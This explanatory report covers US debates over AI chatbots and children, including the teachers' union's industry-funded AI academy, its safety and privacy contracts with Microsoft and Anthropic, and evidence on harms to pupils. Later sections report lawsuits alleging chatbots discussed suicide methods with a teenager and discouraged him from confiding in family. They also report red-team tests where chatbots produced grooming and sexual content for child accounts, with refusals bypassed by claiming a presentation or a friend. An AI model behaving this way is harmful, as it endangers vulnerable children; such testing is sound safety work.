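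Moms for Liberty's *Why We Need Guardrails on Education Technology*, a leaflet on the group's portal with a contact in King County, Washington, is more hostile to classroom technology. It counts AI tools as part of an industry that, it says, has taken billions of dollars without improving results. It recommends laws that would guarantee paper alternatives in every classroom, keep advertising away from children during the school day, and make vendors produce studies showing that their products help students learn. The demand for studies resembles Descovich's comparison with drugs, but it would apply to all educational software, including programs without AI.

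## What does the American Federation of Teachers want, and who pays for its AI training?

The AFT wants teachers to learn to use AI and schools to keep it away from young children. It also wants a ban on companion chatbots for everyone under 16. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic pay for the centre where the union trains teachers, and some of these proposals would restrict their business. The union has asked all three companies to sign contracts limiting what they may do in schools, and by November 2026 Microsoft and Anthropic had signed.

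### The academy and its funders

The AFT and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), announced the National Academy for AI Instruction in July 2025, with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as founding partners. Education International's *Union-powered National Academy for AI Instruction* (2025) describes free training and a curriculum for all 1.8 million AFT members. K-12 Dive reported that the academy hopes to train 400,000 teachers by 2030, which is roughly one in ten of the country's teachers.

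The companies are paying over $20 million across five years, according to *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), a blog post written to inform debate among AFT members. Microsoft promised $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million, a fifth of it in technical help, and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year. If the academy trains as many teachers as it plans to, that comes to less than $60 a teacher, a small amount for companies that hope to sell to schools for decades.

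Under the union's conditions for the funding, educators design and lead the training, the union owns the course materials, and the sessions include tools from several companies, The Independent reported. The NEA set similar terms for its own training programme. These conditions make it hard for one company to use the course to advertise its product. They do less to counter a bias that all three funders share, since none of them gains from a course that persuades teachers to use less AI.

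The arrangement also suited the Trump administration, which the AFT opposes on almost everything else in education. The administration had urged technology companies to pay for AI education, and more than 100 companies and other organisations had signed up by the time of The Independent's report. So the AFT and Moms for Liberty both joined the effort to spread AI education, the AFT through its academy and Moms for Liberty through the White House pledge.

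The union's distinction between AI for teachers and AI for students is hard to maintain in practice. Teachers who know a tool well are more likely to bring it into the classroom, and the companies presumably had that in mind.

### Weingarten at OpenAI

On 23 March 2026, four days after Weingarten said that her union and Moms for Liberty were "together", OpenAI posted *Building an AI-Ready Workforce* (2026), a conversation in which she defended the union's partnership with the company. She appeared with Sean McGarvey, president of North America's Building Trades Unions, and Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy. O'Leary asked the two labour leaders why they would risk their standing by "partnering with the likes of us".

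Weingarten replied that AI would transform the world whatever anyone thought of it, so teachers had to understand it well enough to teach pupils and families. She said school systems were not preparing them. Some had bought a tool that failed on its first day, and others had kept AI out while children got "100 steps ahead of the teachers". The union had stepped in, and demand surprised her. One webinar drew 1,200 sign-ups, and the academy could not keep up. She stressed that the union had picked the companies, not the other way round, because "there are some really bad players in this space".

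This is a good argument for training teachers but a weaker one for letting AI companies pay for it. Weingarten came closest to justifying the companies' funding when she praised the building trades, whose unions and employers run training centres together. She called it "embarrassing" that teachers' unions and school systems had not done the same, except in New York City, where the UFT already had a network of teacher centres. By implication, the companies were paying for something the schools should have provided.

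On OpenAI's stage, she then called for regulation. Companies "will do what companies do", she said, and without government rules "human beings are not gonna be in charge". She wanted guardrails on safety, privacy and misinformation, and a plan for workers who lose their jobs. She accused the Trump administration of caring only about winning the technological race, and she opposed federal preemption of state AI laws. She told O'Leary that the union had asked "your company and others" for a "gold standard agreement on safety and on privacy".

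At the Semafor event, Weingarten had described a contest of "us against [the] money". At OpenAI, she treated AI companies as partners whom the government had failed to regulate. The two positions are compatible, though the second is much friendlier. The conversation at OpenAI was mainly about jobs and training, and nobody raised companion chatbots or a minimum age. Weingarten asked nothing of OpenAI, the company behind the best-known chatbot, on the issue that had supposedly brought her union together with Moms for Liberty.

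### The ten-point plan

Two months later, Weingarten's demands were much more specific. AFT's *Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On* sets out the ten-point plan for public education that she presented on 27 May at the National Press Club in Washington. She called for a ban on screens, including for online tests, from preschool through second grade (about age eight). She also wanted an immediate end to student-facing AI in elementary schools and a "total ban" for students under 16 on "social companion" chatbots that simulate human relationships. Sparks reported her saying that technology in schools had been "a huge experiment on kids".

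Weingarten said she was "not calling for a total ban on AI or a Chromebook bonfire". Under the plan, a 12-year-old in middle school could still use a general-purpose chatbot in class, and a child of any age could use one at home, as long as it did not count as a companion. How much the plan restricted would depend on whether the ban on companions covered only products sold as companions or any program that behaves like one, as ChatGPT can. The AFT's description, chatbots that "simulate human relationships", could mean either.

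The AFT's proposed bans also make no exception for parental consent. A school could not give a seven-year-old an AI tutor even if the parents agreed, whereas Moms for Liberty's model policy would allow it if they had signed the form.

A school district can adopt the first two bans on its own, because it decides what happens in its classrooms. The main exception is online testing that the state requires. According to AFT, the Los Angeles school district, New York City's public schools and the union's New York State affiliate had all adopted a similar framework by September 2026. New York City's version keeps screens and AI out of the younger grades.

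A district can block Character.AI on its laptops and network, but it cannot enforce the companion ban on a child's phone at home. Only a law that binds the companies could do that, and it would need some form of age verification to work. The AFT's announcement gives an age for the ban, but it names no bill and does not say how companies would establish a user's age.

Several of the other demands also need legislation. Weingarten proposed a "tech tax" on the earnings of large technology companies and on some business operations, to make them pay for harms such as jobs lost to AI. Congress or a state legislature would have to pass it, and the announcement gives no rate. Legislators would also have to approve more money for schools. The plan also calls for project-based learning, stronger literacy and attention to pupils' well-being. These mostly concern how schools teach, though Weingarten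 also wanted states to change how they judge schools.

Weingarten drew on research about screens and "cognitive offloading", the habit of letting a machine do one's thinking, and asked for more. She wanted an independent consortium to study the effects of AI and screens on students, without funding from the industries whose products it studied. The union has not applied that condition to its AI training. Teachers control the academy's courses, whereas a funder can bury an unwelcome research finding, which might justify the difference. But designing a course also involves choosing which risks to mention and how seriously to treat them.

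The union also demanded that teachers be allowed to make "classroom-based decisions about technology integration" within state and local rules. This would give teachers more say over a district's tools than Moms for Liberty's model policy does.

*In Pivot, Teachers Union Pitches 'Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On' Plan* (Jones and Beam, 2026) contrasted the speech with the union's decision, less than a year earlier, to work with AI companies. "Pivot" is a fair description of the bans but less fair for the general demand for limits, because the AFT had published nine principles in its "Commonsense Guardrails" in 2024, a year before it received the companies' money.

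### What Microsoft promised

The call for a "gold standard" on safety and privacy was the first part of the plan to produce a result. Weingarten and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, signed a contract on 7 September 2026 and announced it two days later. The text, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), contains ten principles, most of them about data.

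Microsoft may not use anything that pupils or teachers type into its educational AI to train a model, even after removing their names, except for safety systems such as a program that detects signs of self-harm or grooming. It may use anonymous technical data to fix and improve its products, but not to train generative AI. It may not sell the data or use it for advertising. When a district deletes data, Microsoft has up to 180 days to remove it from its active systems. If a product keeps a memory of a pupil between sessions, the pupil must be able to see, erase and turn off that memory.

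One clause deals directly with companion chatbots. It bars Microsoft from giving any school user features that "simulate friendship", foster emotional dependency, encourage the disclosure of sensitive information or keep students engaged longer than the learning task requires. The clause has no age limit, so it protects a 17-year-old as well as a 7-year-old. Within its scope, it is stricter than the ban Weingarten proposed in May.

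The contract does not include her other two bans. It requires Microsoft to let a district switch its AI products off by age or grade, so a district can keep AI out of elementary school or allow it as early as kindergarten. Features that act on a pupil's behalf outside Microsoft's own systems, for example by sending a message or making a purchase, must stay off unless the district turns them on.

The union's announcement goes further than the contract in places. The AFT says the agreement ensures that "students can never be tracked". The contract prohibits behavioural tracking, keystroke logging, long-term profiling and the collection of biometric data such as voiceprints, but a district can permit any of them in writing. An addendum also exempts two Microsoft products that coach students in public speaking.

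The contract's greatest limit is its definition of the products it covers. It applies to generative AI that a company has "primarily designed and marketed" for education, and that people use by logging in under an agreement with a school. It expressly excludes general-purpose search, office and workplace products, even when a school has licensed them. Pupils could therefore use two Microsoft AI tools on the same laptop, only one of which is covered by the contract's protections.

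The definition also determines when the contract applies at home. A pupil who does homework there on a school account, with an educational product, has the same protections as in class. The contract does not cover the pupil's personal account with Microsoft's consumer chatbot or Character.AI. Most of the conversations that worry Descovich and Weingarten probably take place on personal accounts.

### Who can enforce it?

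A district gets these protections only if it asks Microsoft to add them to its agreement, and Microsoft must have a simple procedure for adding them. Under Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet*, any American district can make the request from 1 November 2026, for a new or existing agreement. The district can then enforce the terms like any others in its contract. If Microsoft seriously breaches them and does not fix the breach, the district can end the contract and seek damages.

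Michael Mulgrew, the UFT's president, said this "empowers school districts to end agreements and seek damages from bad actors". That is correct, but a district can seek only the remedies "available under its agreement or applicable law". The standard adds promises that districts can enforce, but no new penalty for breaking them. A small district would still have to discover a breach, prove it and pay for a legal dispute with one of the world's largest companies.

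The academy and the AFT can remove Microsoft from the standard for a serious breach and announce the removal. But they must first give Microsoft time to fix the problem, and if it is working diligently on a fix, they cannot act just because the fix is unfinished. They must also normally give Microsoft five business days to comment on any public statement. In urgent cases, such as a serious threat to pupils' safety, they can go straight to court.

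The contract lasts two years and lapses unless both sides renew it. Microsoft can also leave with 60 days' notice. In either case, its most important privacy promises, not to sell the data or train AI on it, remain binding. The contract doesn't list the ban on companion features as permanent, but a district that has put the ban into its own agreement would keep it for as long as that agreement runs.

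Parents cannot enforce any of this. The agreement gives nearly all the control to the district, although the AFT announced it under a headline about giving control to "Parents and Educators". Parents get a plain-language guide and answers to common questions, but the contract provides that no third party may rely on those materials or enforce the section that requires them. Parents of younger pupils can also inspect and erase a product's memory of their child, through the school. For children under 13, the district must obtain parental consent where federal privacy law requires it. A parent who simply does not want a child to use AI gains no right to refuse, and that right is central to Moms for Liberty's programme.

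When Weingarten announced the agreement, she said that "anything less than legally enforceable provisions is simply a wish list." By that test, the standard is still a wish list in every district that has not asked for it. But she called it "a very important first step" in Fortune (2026) and told reporters that the union would "keep fighting" for federal and state standards.

Fairplay, the children's group behind the call for a five-year pause on AI in schools, praised the unions but said they "should never have been in this position in the first place". Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* reports that its director, Josh Golin, argued that Congress and the states should already have passed industry-wide standards that attorneys general could enforce. He also objected that the agreement puts the burden on schools. A law would cover every district from the day it took effect,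 let a public official sue violators, and bind companies that refuse to sign anything. The standard can reach only companies that want teachers' approval, and the "really bad players" whom Weingarten mentioned at OpenAI are unlikely to be among them.

The main argument for the contract is that it offers protection sooner than legislation would. Weingarten argued that nobody else had acted, and a district that wanted protection in autumn 2026 could not get it from a bill that Congress had not passed. A signed contract also shows legislators that a large company can accept such terms, which makes it harder for others to call them impossible.

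### Anthropic signs and OpenAI does not

Anthropic announced in July that it was working with the AFT to align its terms with the planned standard, and it signed two months after Microsoft. On 10 November, the AFT announced that the agreement made the standards enforceable in "thousands of U.S. K-12 schools" (AFT, 2026). Modan (2026) reported in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* that Weingarten hoped the safeguards would one day be "embedded in law".

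The union described its agreement with Anthropic as stronger than Microsoft's in that it applies automatically to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the AFT's announcement. However, the version of the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) that Anthropic signed has the same request procedure as Microsoft's and offers the protections "upon request". Both can be true if Anthropic chose to give its existing customers more than the shared text requires, but a district would still be wise to get the terms in writing.

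Claude for Teachers, which Anthropic launched in July 2026, is a version of its chatbot for verified school educators rather than children, with links to the academic standards of all 50 states. Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for schools and districts* offers it to schools free. Sparks (2026), in *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude*, describes the agreed safeguards as applying to this tool. The agreement protects pupils' information when a teacher pastes in an essay or a list of grades. That protection is useful, but it has almost no bearing on whether a child should talk to a chatbot.

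In September Weingarten said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both "expressed willingness to do this kind of agreement" and that she hoped they would sign soon. Anthropic signed, but OpenAI apparently had not by early December, although it is the academy's second-largest funder and Weingarten had asked for such an agreement at its own event in March.

OpenAI's signature would affect any version of ChatGPT it designs for schools. It would change little for teenagers who use ordinary ChatGPT on their phones, because the standard excludes general-purpose products and personal accounts. Even if all three of the academy's funders signed, the union's contracts would leave most of children's access to chatbots to parents, the companies' own rules and the law.

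### Does the money compromise the union?

Critics from different camps have objected to the AFT's partnership. Emily Cherkin and Denise Champney, who oppose much of the technology in classrooms, reject it on principle. In *An Uncomfortable Union*, they wrote that there "isn't a way to use AI ethically" because companies built the models on plagiarised work and only a few powerful firms benefit. They described Weingarten as "downright gleeful" as she signed the agreement with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. No condition on the funding could answer their ethical objection, which would apply equally to a course that the union funded itself.

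Meg Leta Jones, who with a co-author described the May speech as a pivot, had already objected to the companies' influence over classrooms in her article for the Institute for Family Studies. Her objection would still apply even if AI were harmless and the companies had trained their models only on their own writing.

The August 2025 blog post for AFT members complained that the union had published neither its contracts with the companies nor a full account of the "money, goods and services" that changed hands. The AFT has since published its safety agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic. They cover products and data, but not what the funders can ask for in return for their grants.

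The union replies that teachers are in charge. They lead the courses and own the materials, and the union chose its partners. Its conduct since 2025 partly supports this. Taking the companies' money did not stop Weingarten from calling, within a year, for a tax on large technology companies and an end to pupils' use of AI in elementary schools, a market that Microsoft, for one, would like to keep.

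Funding can influence a group's proposals without silencing its criticism. The proposals are harshest on companion chatbots, which are not the main business of any of the three funders, and mildest on teenagers' use of general-purpose chatbots, which is OpenAI's main connection with children. There is no evidence that the funding caused this, and plenty of people with no funding from AI companies also think companions are the more dangerous product. But the union depends on these companies for its training, so it cannot easily prove that the money played no part.

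The companies gain a good name among teachers. Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic said that the company's work in schools "is only possible if teachers, students and school systems trust us". Weingarten had told OpenAI's audience that schoolteachers trusted the union to find its way through AI, in contrast with the "complete fear" she saw elsewhere. The contract calls the standard a "seal of excellence". The AFT is lending its members' trust to companies that badly need it, which gives the union bargaining power and a reason to want the partnership to look successful.

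Under the Microsoft contract, the academy has to decide whether Microsoft, its largest funder, has broken its promises. If a district or a pupil sues the AFT over harm from one of Microsoft's educational products, Microsoft will defend the union and pay any damages, provided the union lets it control the defence. This protection is sensible, since the union did not build the product, but in a pupil's lawsuit it would put the AFT and Microsoft on the same side against the child's family.

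Within a year, Microsoft must also fund a study of how well AI products used in schools work for different groups of pupils. The academy or a university will choose the researchers, and Microsoft may not edit, delay or suppress their findings. These are strong safeguards for industry-funded research, but in May Weingarten had asked for a stricter rule, under which the industry would not pay for any research on its own products.

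## How strong is the evidence that chatbots harm children?

There is good evidence that chatbots have given dangerous and sexual replies to users who presented themselves as children. In one careful experiment, an unrestricted chatbot left pupils worse at maths. The evidence that chatbots make children lonely or depressed is much weaker, because most of it comes from surveys that cannot separate cause from effect. Companion chatbots do worst in safety tests, but most children use general-purpose chatbots.

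### How many children use chatbots, and for what?

Two-thirds of American children aged 9 to 17 have used a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). The group, which campaigns for safer technology for children, surveyed 1,204 children of those ages between 18 and 26 March 2026. The share who had used a chatbot was 58 percent among those aged 9 to 12 and 77 percent among those aged 16 and 17. The group's headline figure of 86 percent came from asking whether children "use or interact with any type of AI", and a child who had only read the AI summary above search results could say yes.

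Many children use chatbots before the usual minimum age of 13. Common Sense Media asked another 1,211 children about using chatbots and companions in their free time, and 36 percent of the 9-year-olds and 55 percent of the 11-year-olds had used one. A quarter of those aged 9 to 12 used one at least weekly, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

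Schoolwork is one of the main things teenagers use chatbots for. The Pew Research Center, which takes no position on policy, surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. Its report *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) found that 64 percent used chatbots and about three in ten did so daily. A second report on the survey, *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), found that 54 percent had used a chatbot for schoolwork, 47 percent for fun and only 16 percent for casual conversation.

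Parents give lower figures. Echelon Insights polled 1,511 parents of public-school pupils from 12 to 18 February for the National Parents Union's *Parents Demand Real AI Guardrails* (2026) (dates from Vilcarino, *How Do Parents Want Schools to Handle AI?*, 2026). Of these parents, 56 percent said their child used chatbots, and the figure was 68 percent among parents of high-school pupils. Some of them were probably mistaken. When Pew questioned teenagers and their own parents, 64 percent of the teenagers said they used chatbots, but only about half of the parents said their teenager did.

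Use of companion chatbots is harder to measure. Common Sense Media (2025) surveyed 1,060 teenagers in April and May 2025, and 72 percent said they had used an AI companion at least once. But the researcher Jacqueline Nesi cautioned in Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* that some may have counted any chatbot. A third said they had used companions for social interaction and relationships, which is closer to what worries Descovich and Weingarten. In March 2026, when Common Sense Media asked children which AI tool they used most, 40 percent named ChatGPT and 24 percent a Google product. No companion app was named often enough to be listed separately in the results, though by then Character.AI had barred minors from open-ended chat.

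Estimates of how many young people turn to chatbots with personal problems range from 12 percent to nearly 60 percent, mainly because researchers asked about different things. Pew asked about emotional support. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, asked about mental health advice. The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention charity, asked students whether they used AI when they felt bad.

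| Survey | Sample and date | Use in question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 aged 13–17, Sept–Oct 2025 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 aged 12–21, Nov 2025 | Mental health advice | 19% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 aged 9–17, March 2026 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% of those who use AI |
| The Jed Foundation | Over 5,500 middle and high school students, Oct 2025–April 2026 | Any use when sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 60% |

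A student who is stressed about an essay and asks ChatGPT for help with it may count in the Jed Foundation's figure but not in Pew's. The foundation's students also came from 21 schools and districts that had enrolled in its programmes, so they do not represent the country. The figures of 12 and 19 percent are better guides to serious personal use.

That use may be growing. Earlier in 2025, about one in eight Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025). By November, nearly one in five had.

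### Dangerous advice and sexual content

The most detailed accounts of harm come from parents who have sued. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. That October she sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida. She alleged that he had become attached to one of its characters, and that it drew him into sexual conversations and responded dangerously when he wrote about suicide. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties, including Google, told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. They did not publish the terms, and the settlement does not establish that the chatbot caused his death.

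Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its reply that November, OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The case concerns a general-purpose chatbot, which Adam first used for schoolwork, so it would not be a straightforward example in a debate about companion apps.

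States have also sued chatbot companies. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies in January 2026, and Florida's sued OpenAI in June. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot in some cases assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. These allegations have not been proven, and OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Education Week reported on a separate lawsuit about a 13-year-old who consulted Google's Gemini about her mental health on a school-issued Chromebook.

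A legal complaint is one side's account, but chat logs can show exactly what a chatbot wrote to a child. The logs are strong evidence that the chatbot failed but weaker evidence that the failure caused a death, because a suicidal teenager usually has other troubles and nobody can know what would have happened without the chatbot. Lawsuits also cannot show how common such failures are. McBain and colleagues estimate that 8.2 million Americans aged 12 to 21 have asked chatbots for mental health advice, and very few of them will appear in a court filing.

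Tests by adults who pose as teenagers can cover many more conversations. The Jed Foundation's *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help* cites one published in August 2025 by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group's researchers set up ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They often got past a refusal by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend. They then sent the same 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's interface for developers, and 53 percent of the 1,200 replies were harmful. That interface is not the app a teenager uses, so the percentage is a poor estimate of what a child would see. The conversations on the teenage accounts are better evidence, although there were far fewer.

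The largest test of this kind for sexual content involved Character.AI. Two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, had adults use accounts registered to children to talk with 50 of its characters for 50 hours. In September 2025, before the company restricted minors' access, the groups reported 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes. The largest category was grooming and sexual exploitation. The testers chose the characters and decided what counted as harmful, but even if half of their judgements were too severe, a child could have encountered harmful content within minutes.

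Brewster and colleagues compared the two types of product more directly in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (2025). They presented 25 chatbots with messages from imaginary adolescents facing suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or a drug problem. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately 83 percent of the time, and companions 22 percent. General-purpose chatbots referred the user to outside help in 73 percent of cases, and companions in 11 percent. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study used just three scenarios, but the gap is too wide to be explained by how the messages were worded.

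These tests show what chatbots can do when someone tries to get harmful responses from them. Researchers have to ask children how often they encounter such responses. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 17 percent of the children who had used chatbots said one had shown or told them something that "wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone your age". The share was nearly as high, at 16 percent, among those aged 9 to 12. The question could cover anything from a swear word to sexual role-play, so the 17 percent figure does not measure how many children were seriously harmed. Only a third of the children who reported such an experience had told a trusted adult the last time it happened, which suggests that parents' complaints understate the problem.

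Chatbots also direct some children to help. Among children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39 percent said a chatbot had told them where they could get mental health support. The figure was 48 percent among those who were also lonely. Many of the others may have had ordinary problems that didn't need a referral. But 48 percent of these lonely children is low for a product that millions of young people consult in distress.

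### Do chatbots make children lonely or dependent?

Children who use AI more are lonelier. In Common Sense Media's survey, 54 percent of daily users said they felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of those who used AI less than once a month or never. Daily users rated their happiness at 7.9 out of 10 on average, while children who never used AI rated theirs at 8.5. The Jed Foundation found that students who used AI for companionship or emotional support had poorer mental health and a greater history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Gallup also found this pattern outside the United States. It surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and the third who had used AI as a companion reported more loneliness (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

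These surveys cannot show whether AI use or distress came first. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), Kayla Anderson, who led the Jed Foundation's research, said that AI might be contributing to students' distress, or distressed students might be turning to AI. Other findings support the second explanation. In McBain's survey, young people who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health had nearly twice the odds of asking a chatbot for advice. In a survey of more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, the Jed Foundation and the research company Surgo Health found that 65 percent of those who used AI for their mental health did so because they had no one they trusted to confide in.

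Both explanations may be true. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data pointed to a loop, in which struggling children seek out AI and the AI "may be exacerbating" their troubles. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same children for months and see whether a change in chatbot use came before a change in mood. Even then, something else, such as a bereavement, could have caused both changes.

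Experiments could settle more than surveys, but the relevant ones have recruited adults. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), a four-week study by MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT. People who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers randomised the chatbot's version and the topic, not the amount of use, so this result, like the surveys, doesn't show that heavy use was the cause. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to an AI companion eased adults' loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. That relief was short-term, and teenagers who are still learning to make friends may respond differently.

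Surveys measure children's dependence on AI crudely. Common Sense Media reports that 29 percent of the children who use AI show a sign of dependency. Children counted if they agreed with at least one of three statements: that a month without AI would be hard, that homework was difficult to start or finish without it, or that AI sometimes understood them better than most people do. The 29 percent can therefore include both a teenager who relies on ChatGPT for algebra and one who has withdrawn from friends. Only 11 percent agreed with the statement about being understood, which is the closest to emotional dependence, but the share was twice as high among children who found it hard to make friends.

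Most children do not seem captivated by chatbots. When Common Sense Media asked which platform they could not live without, 4 percent chose ChatGPT, while 66 percent of those aged 9 to 12 and 32 percent of teenagers chose YouTube. Only 11 percent of the teenagers who used AI enjoyed it "a lot". *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for the technology think tank ITIF, rejects the "addiction" narrative, and these figures support that view. It also accepts that recent child suicides and other tragedies show a need for effective regulation. Averages can hide a small group in serious trouble, and the case for protecting children from emotional dependence has always been mainly about that group.

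Many young people say that chatbots help them. In McBain's survey, 92 percent of those who had asked chatbots for mental health advice rated it as somewhat or very helpful. That figure measures satisfaction, not recovery, and chatbots are good at telling people what they want to hear. About two in five teenage users of companions had applied skills they practised there to their real lives, according to the California School Boards Association's summary *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. In the Surgo Health survey, short-term relief was common but did not consistently last. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* reports that neutral or negative experiences were more common when AI replaced other care than when it added to it.

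Of the young people who had asked chatbots for mental health advice, 63 percent had told nobody. Jonathan Cantor, a co-author of the study, said in RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) that this makes it especially important for adults to raise the subject. The survey included adults up to 21, who may have good reason not to tell their parents. But such secrecy complicates any policy that relies on a parent noticing a problem.

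### What happens to learning when AI does the thinking?

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment on schoolwork with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In the autumn of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising maths. Because chance decided who got the chatbot, the groups should otherwise have been alike, so a difference in results can be attributed to the chatbot.

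In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic the pupils had already covered, and the pupils then worked on practice problems. Some classes had only their notes and textbooks. Others also had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which would give them the answer if they asked. The remaining classes had a tutor built on the same model, which was instructed to give hints and withhold the answer. Teachers had supplied this tutor with correct solutions and common mistakes. At the end of each session, every pupil took a test without notes or AI.

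The ordinary chatbot raised pupils' practice scores by 48 percent, and the tutor raised them by 127 percent. But on the test, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had used only their books, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the pupils with books. If the pupils with books had averaged 30 points out of 100 on both the practice and the test, the pupils with the ordinary chatbot would have scored about 44 in practice and 25 on the test, and those with the tutor about 68 and 30.

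The likely reason is that many pupils used the ordinary chatbot to get answers, and so skipped the effort that would have taught them the method. They did not think they had learned less. It is less clear why the tutor avoided this harm because, unlike the ordinary chatbot, it both withheld answers and had correct solutions to work from. The ordinary chatbot was wrong about half the time. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which could make their explanations more useful or copying from them more tempting.

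The tutor prevented harm, but it helped pupils less than their practice scores suggest. Although the tutor was expensive, pupils who used it did no better on the test than pupils with a textbook. The experiment also covered only four sessions in one subject at one school, so it cannot show what years of such practice would do.

Other trials found a clearer benefit. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) evaluated a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary pupils used Microsoft's Copilot with a teacher's guidance. The pupils' scores on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to lift an average pupil above roughly 62 percent of the comparison group. But the comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional hours with a teacher. Education Week summarised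 a wider review of the research as showing that some uses of AI were more promising than others and almost all came with caveats.

American teenagers use chatbots in ways that could help or harm their learning. McClain and colleagues found that one in ten do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, while 45 percent never use one for it. About six in ten think that pupils at their school use AI to cheat at least somewhat often, though this is only their impression of what other pupils do. Common Sense Media found that children who have trouble concentrating on assignments use AI for schoolwork more often than other children, which may give them help they need or let them avoid the practice they need most.

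### Horvath's case against classroom technology

Weingarten and many politicians have relied on a much broader argument by Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist and education consultant. Horvath told the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2026 that today's young people are the first generation in modern times to do worse than their parents on standard measures of attention, memory, literacy and numeracy. He blames much of the decline on screens in schools. He also argues that, on average across many studies, classroom technology helps pupils less than other ways of improving teaching.

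School test scores in the United States have fallen, but this is poor evidence that chatbots harm children, because the decline began in the 2010s, years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. School laptops, smartphones and social media all spread in those years, and the pandemic then closed schools, so the decline alone cannot show which of these changes caused it.

International comparisons also only partly fit his argument. In the OECD's 2022 PISA tests of 15-year-olds, pupils who spent up to an hour a day on devices for learning at school scored 14 points higher in maths than those who spent none. Much heavier use was associated with lower scores. This is another correlation, and schools that use devices moderately may be better in other ways. But it suggests that the amount and purpose of use matter, which is hard to reconcile with a general case against screens.

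His comparison of averages has drawn a more technical objection. The method owes much to the education researcher John Hattie, who combined thousands of studies to rank school programmes. Robert Slavin, who spent his career evaluating such programmes, argued in *John Hattie Is Wrong* (2018) that such averages mix rigorous trials with weak ones that exaggerate the benefits. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, found that the typical effect in randomised trials with standardised tests was only about 0.1 standard deviations. By that measure, a modest effect may be a fairly good result for a technology.

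The Turkish experiment supports Horvath's claim that learning takes effort and that a tool that removes the effort can remove the learning. It is better evidence for limiting what chatbots do in lessons than his figures about a generation's decline, because it tested a chatbot and had a comparison group. It also showed that a differently designed chatbot could avoid the harm, which is a reason to choose classroom AI carefully rather than ban all of it.

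### Privacy

Children tell chatbots a good deal about themselves. According to CSBA's summary of the 2025 survey, about a quarter of the teenagers who used companions had shared personal information. By March 2026, 37 percent of the children who used AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, and 57 percent had asked about their health or body. A company that keeps these conversations may have information about a 12-year-old that the child's parents and doctors don't.

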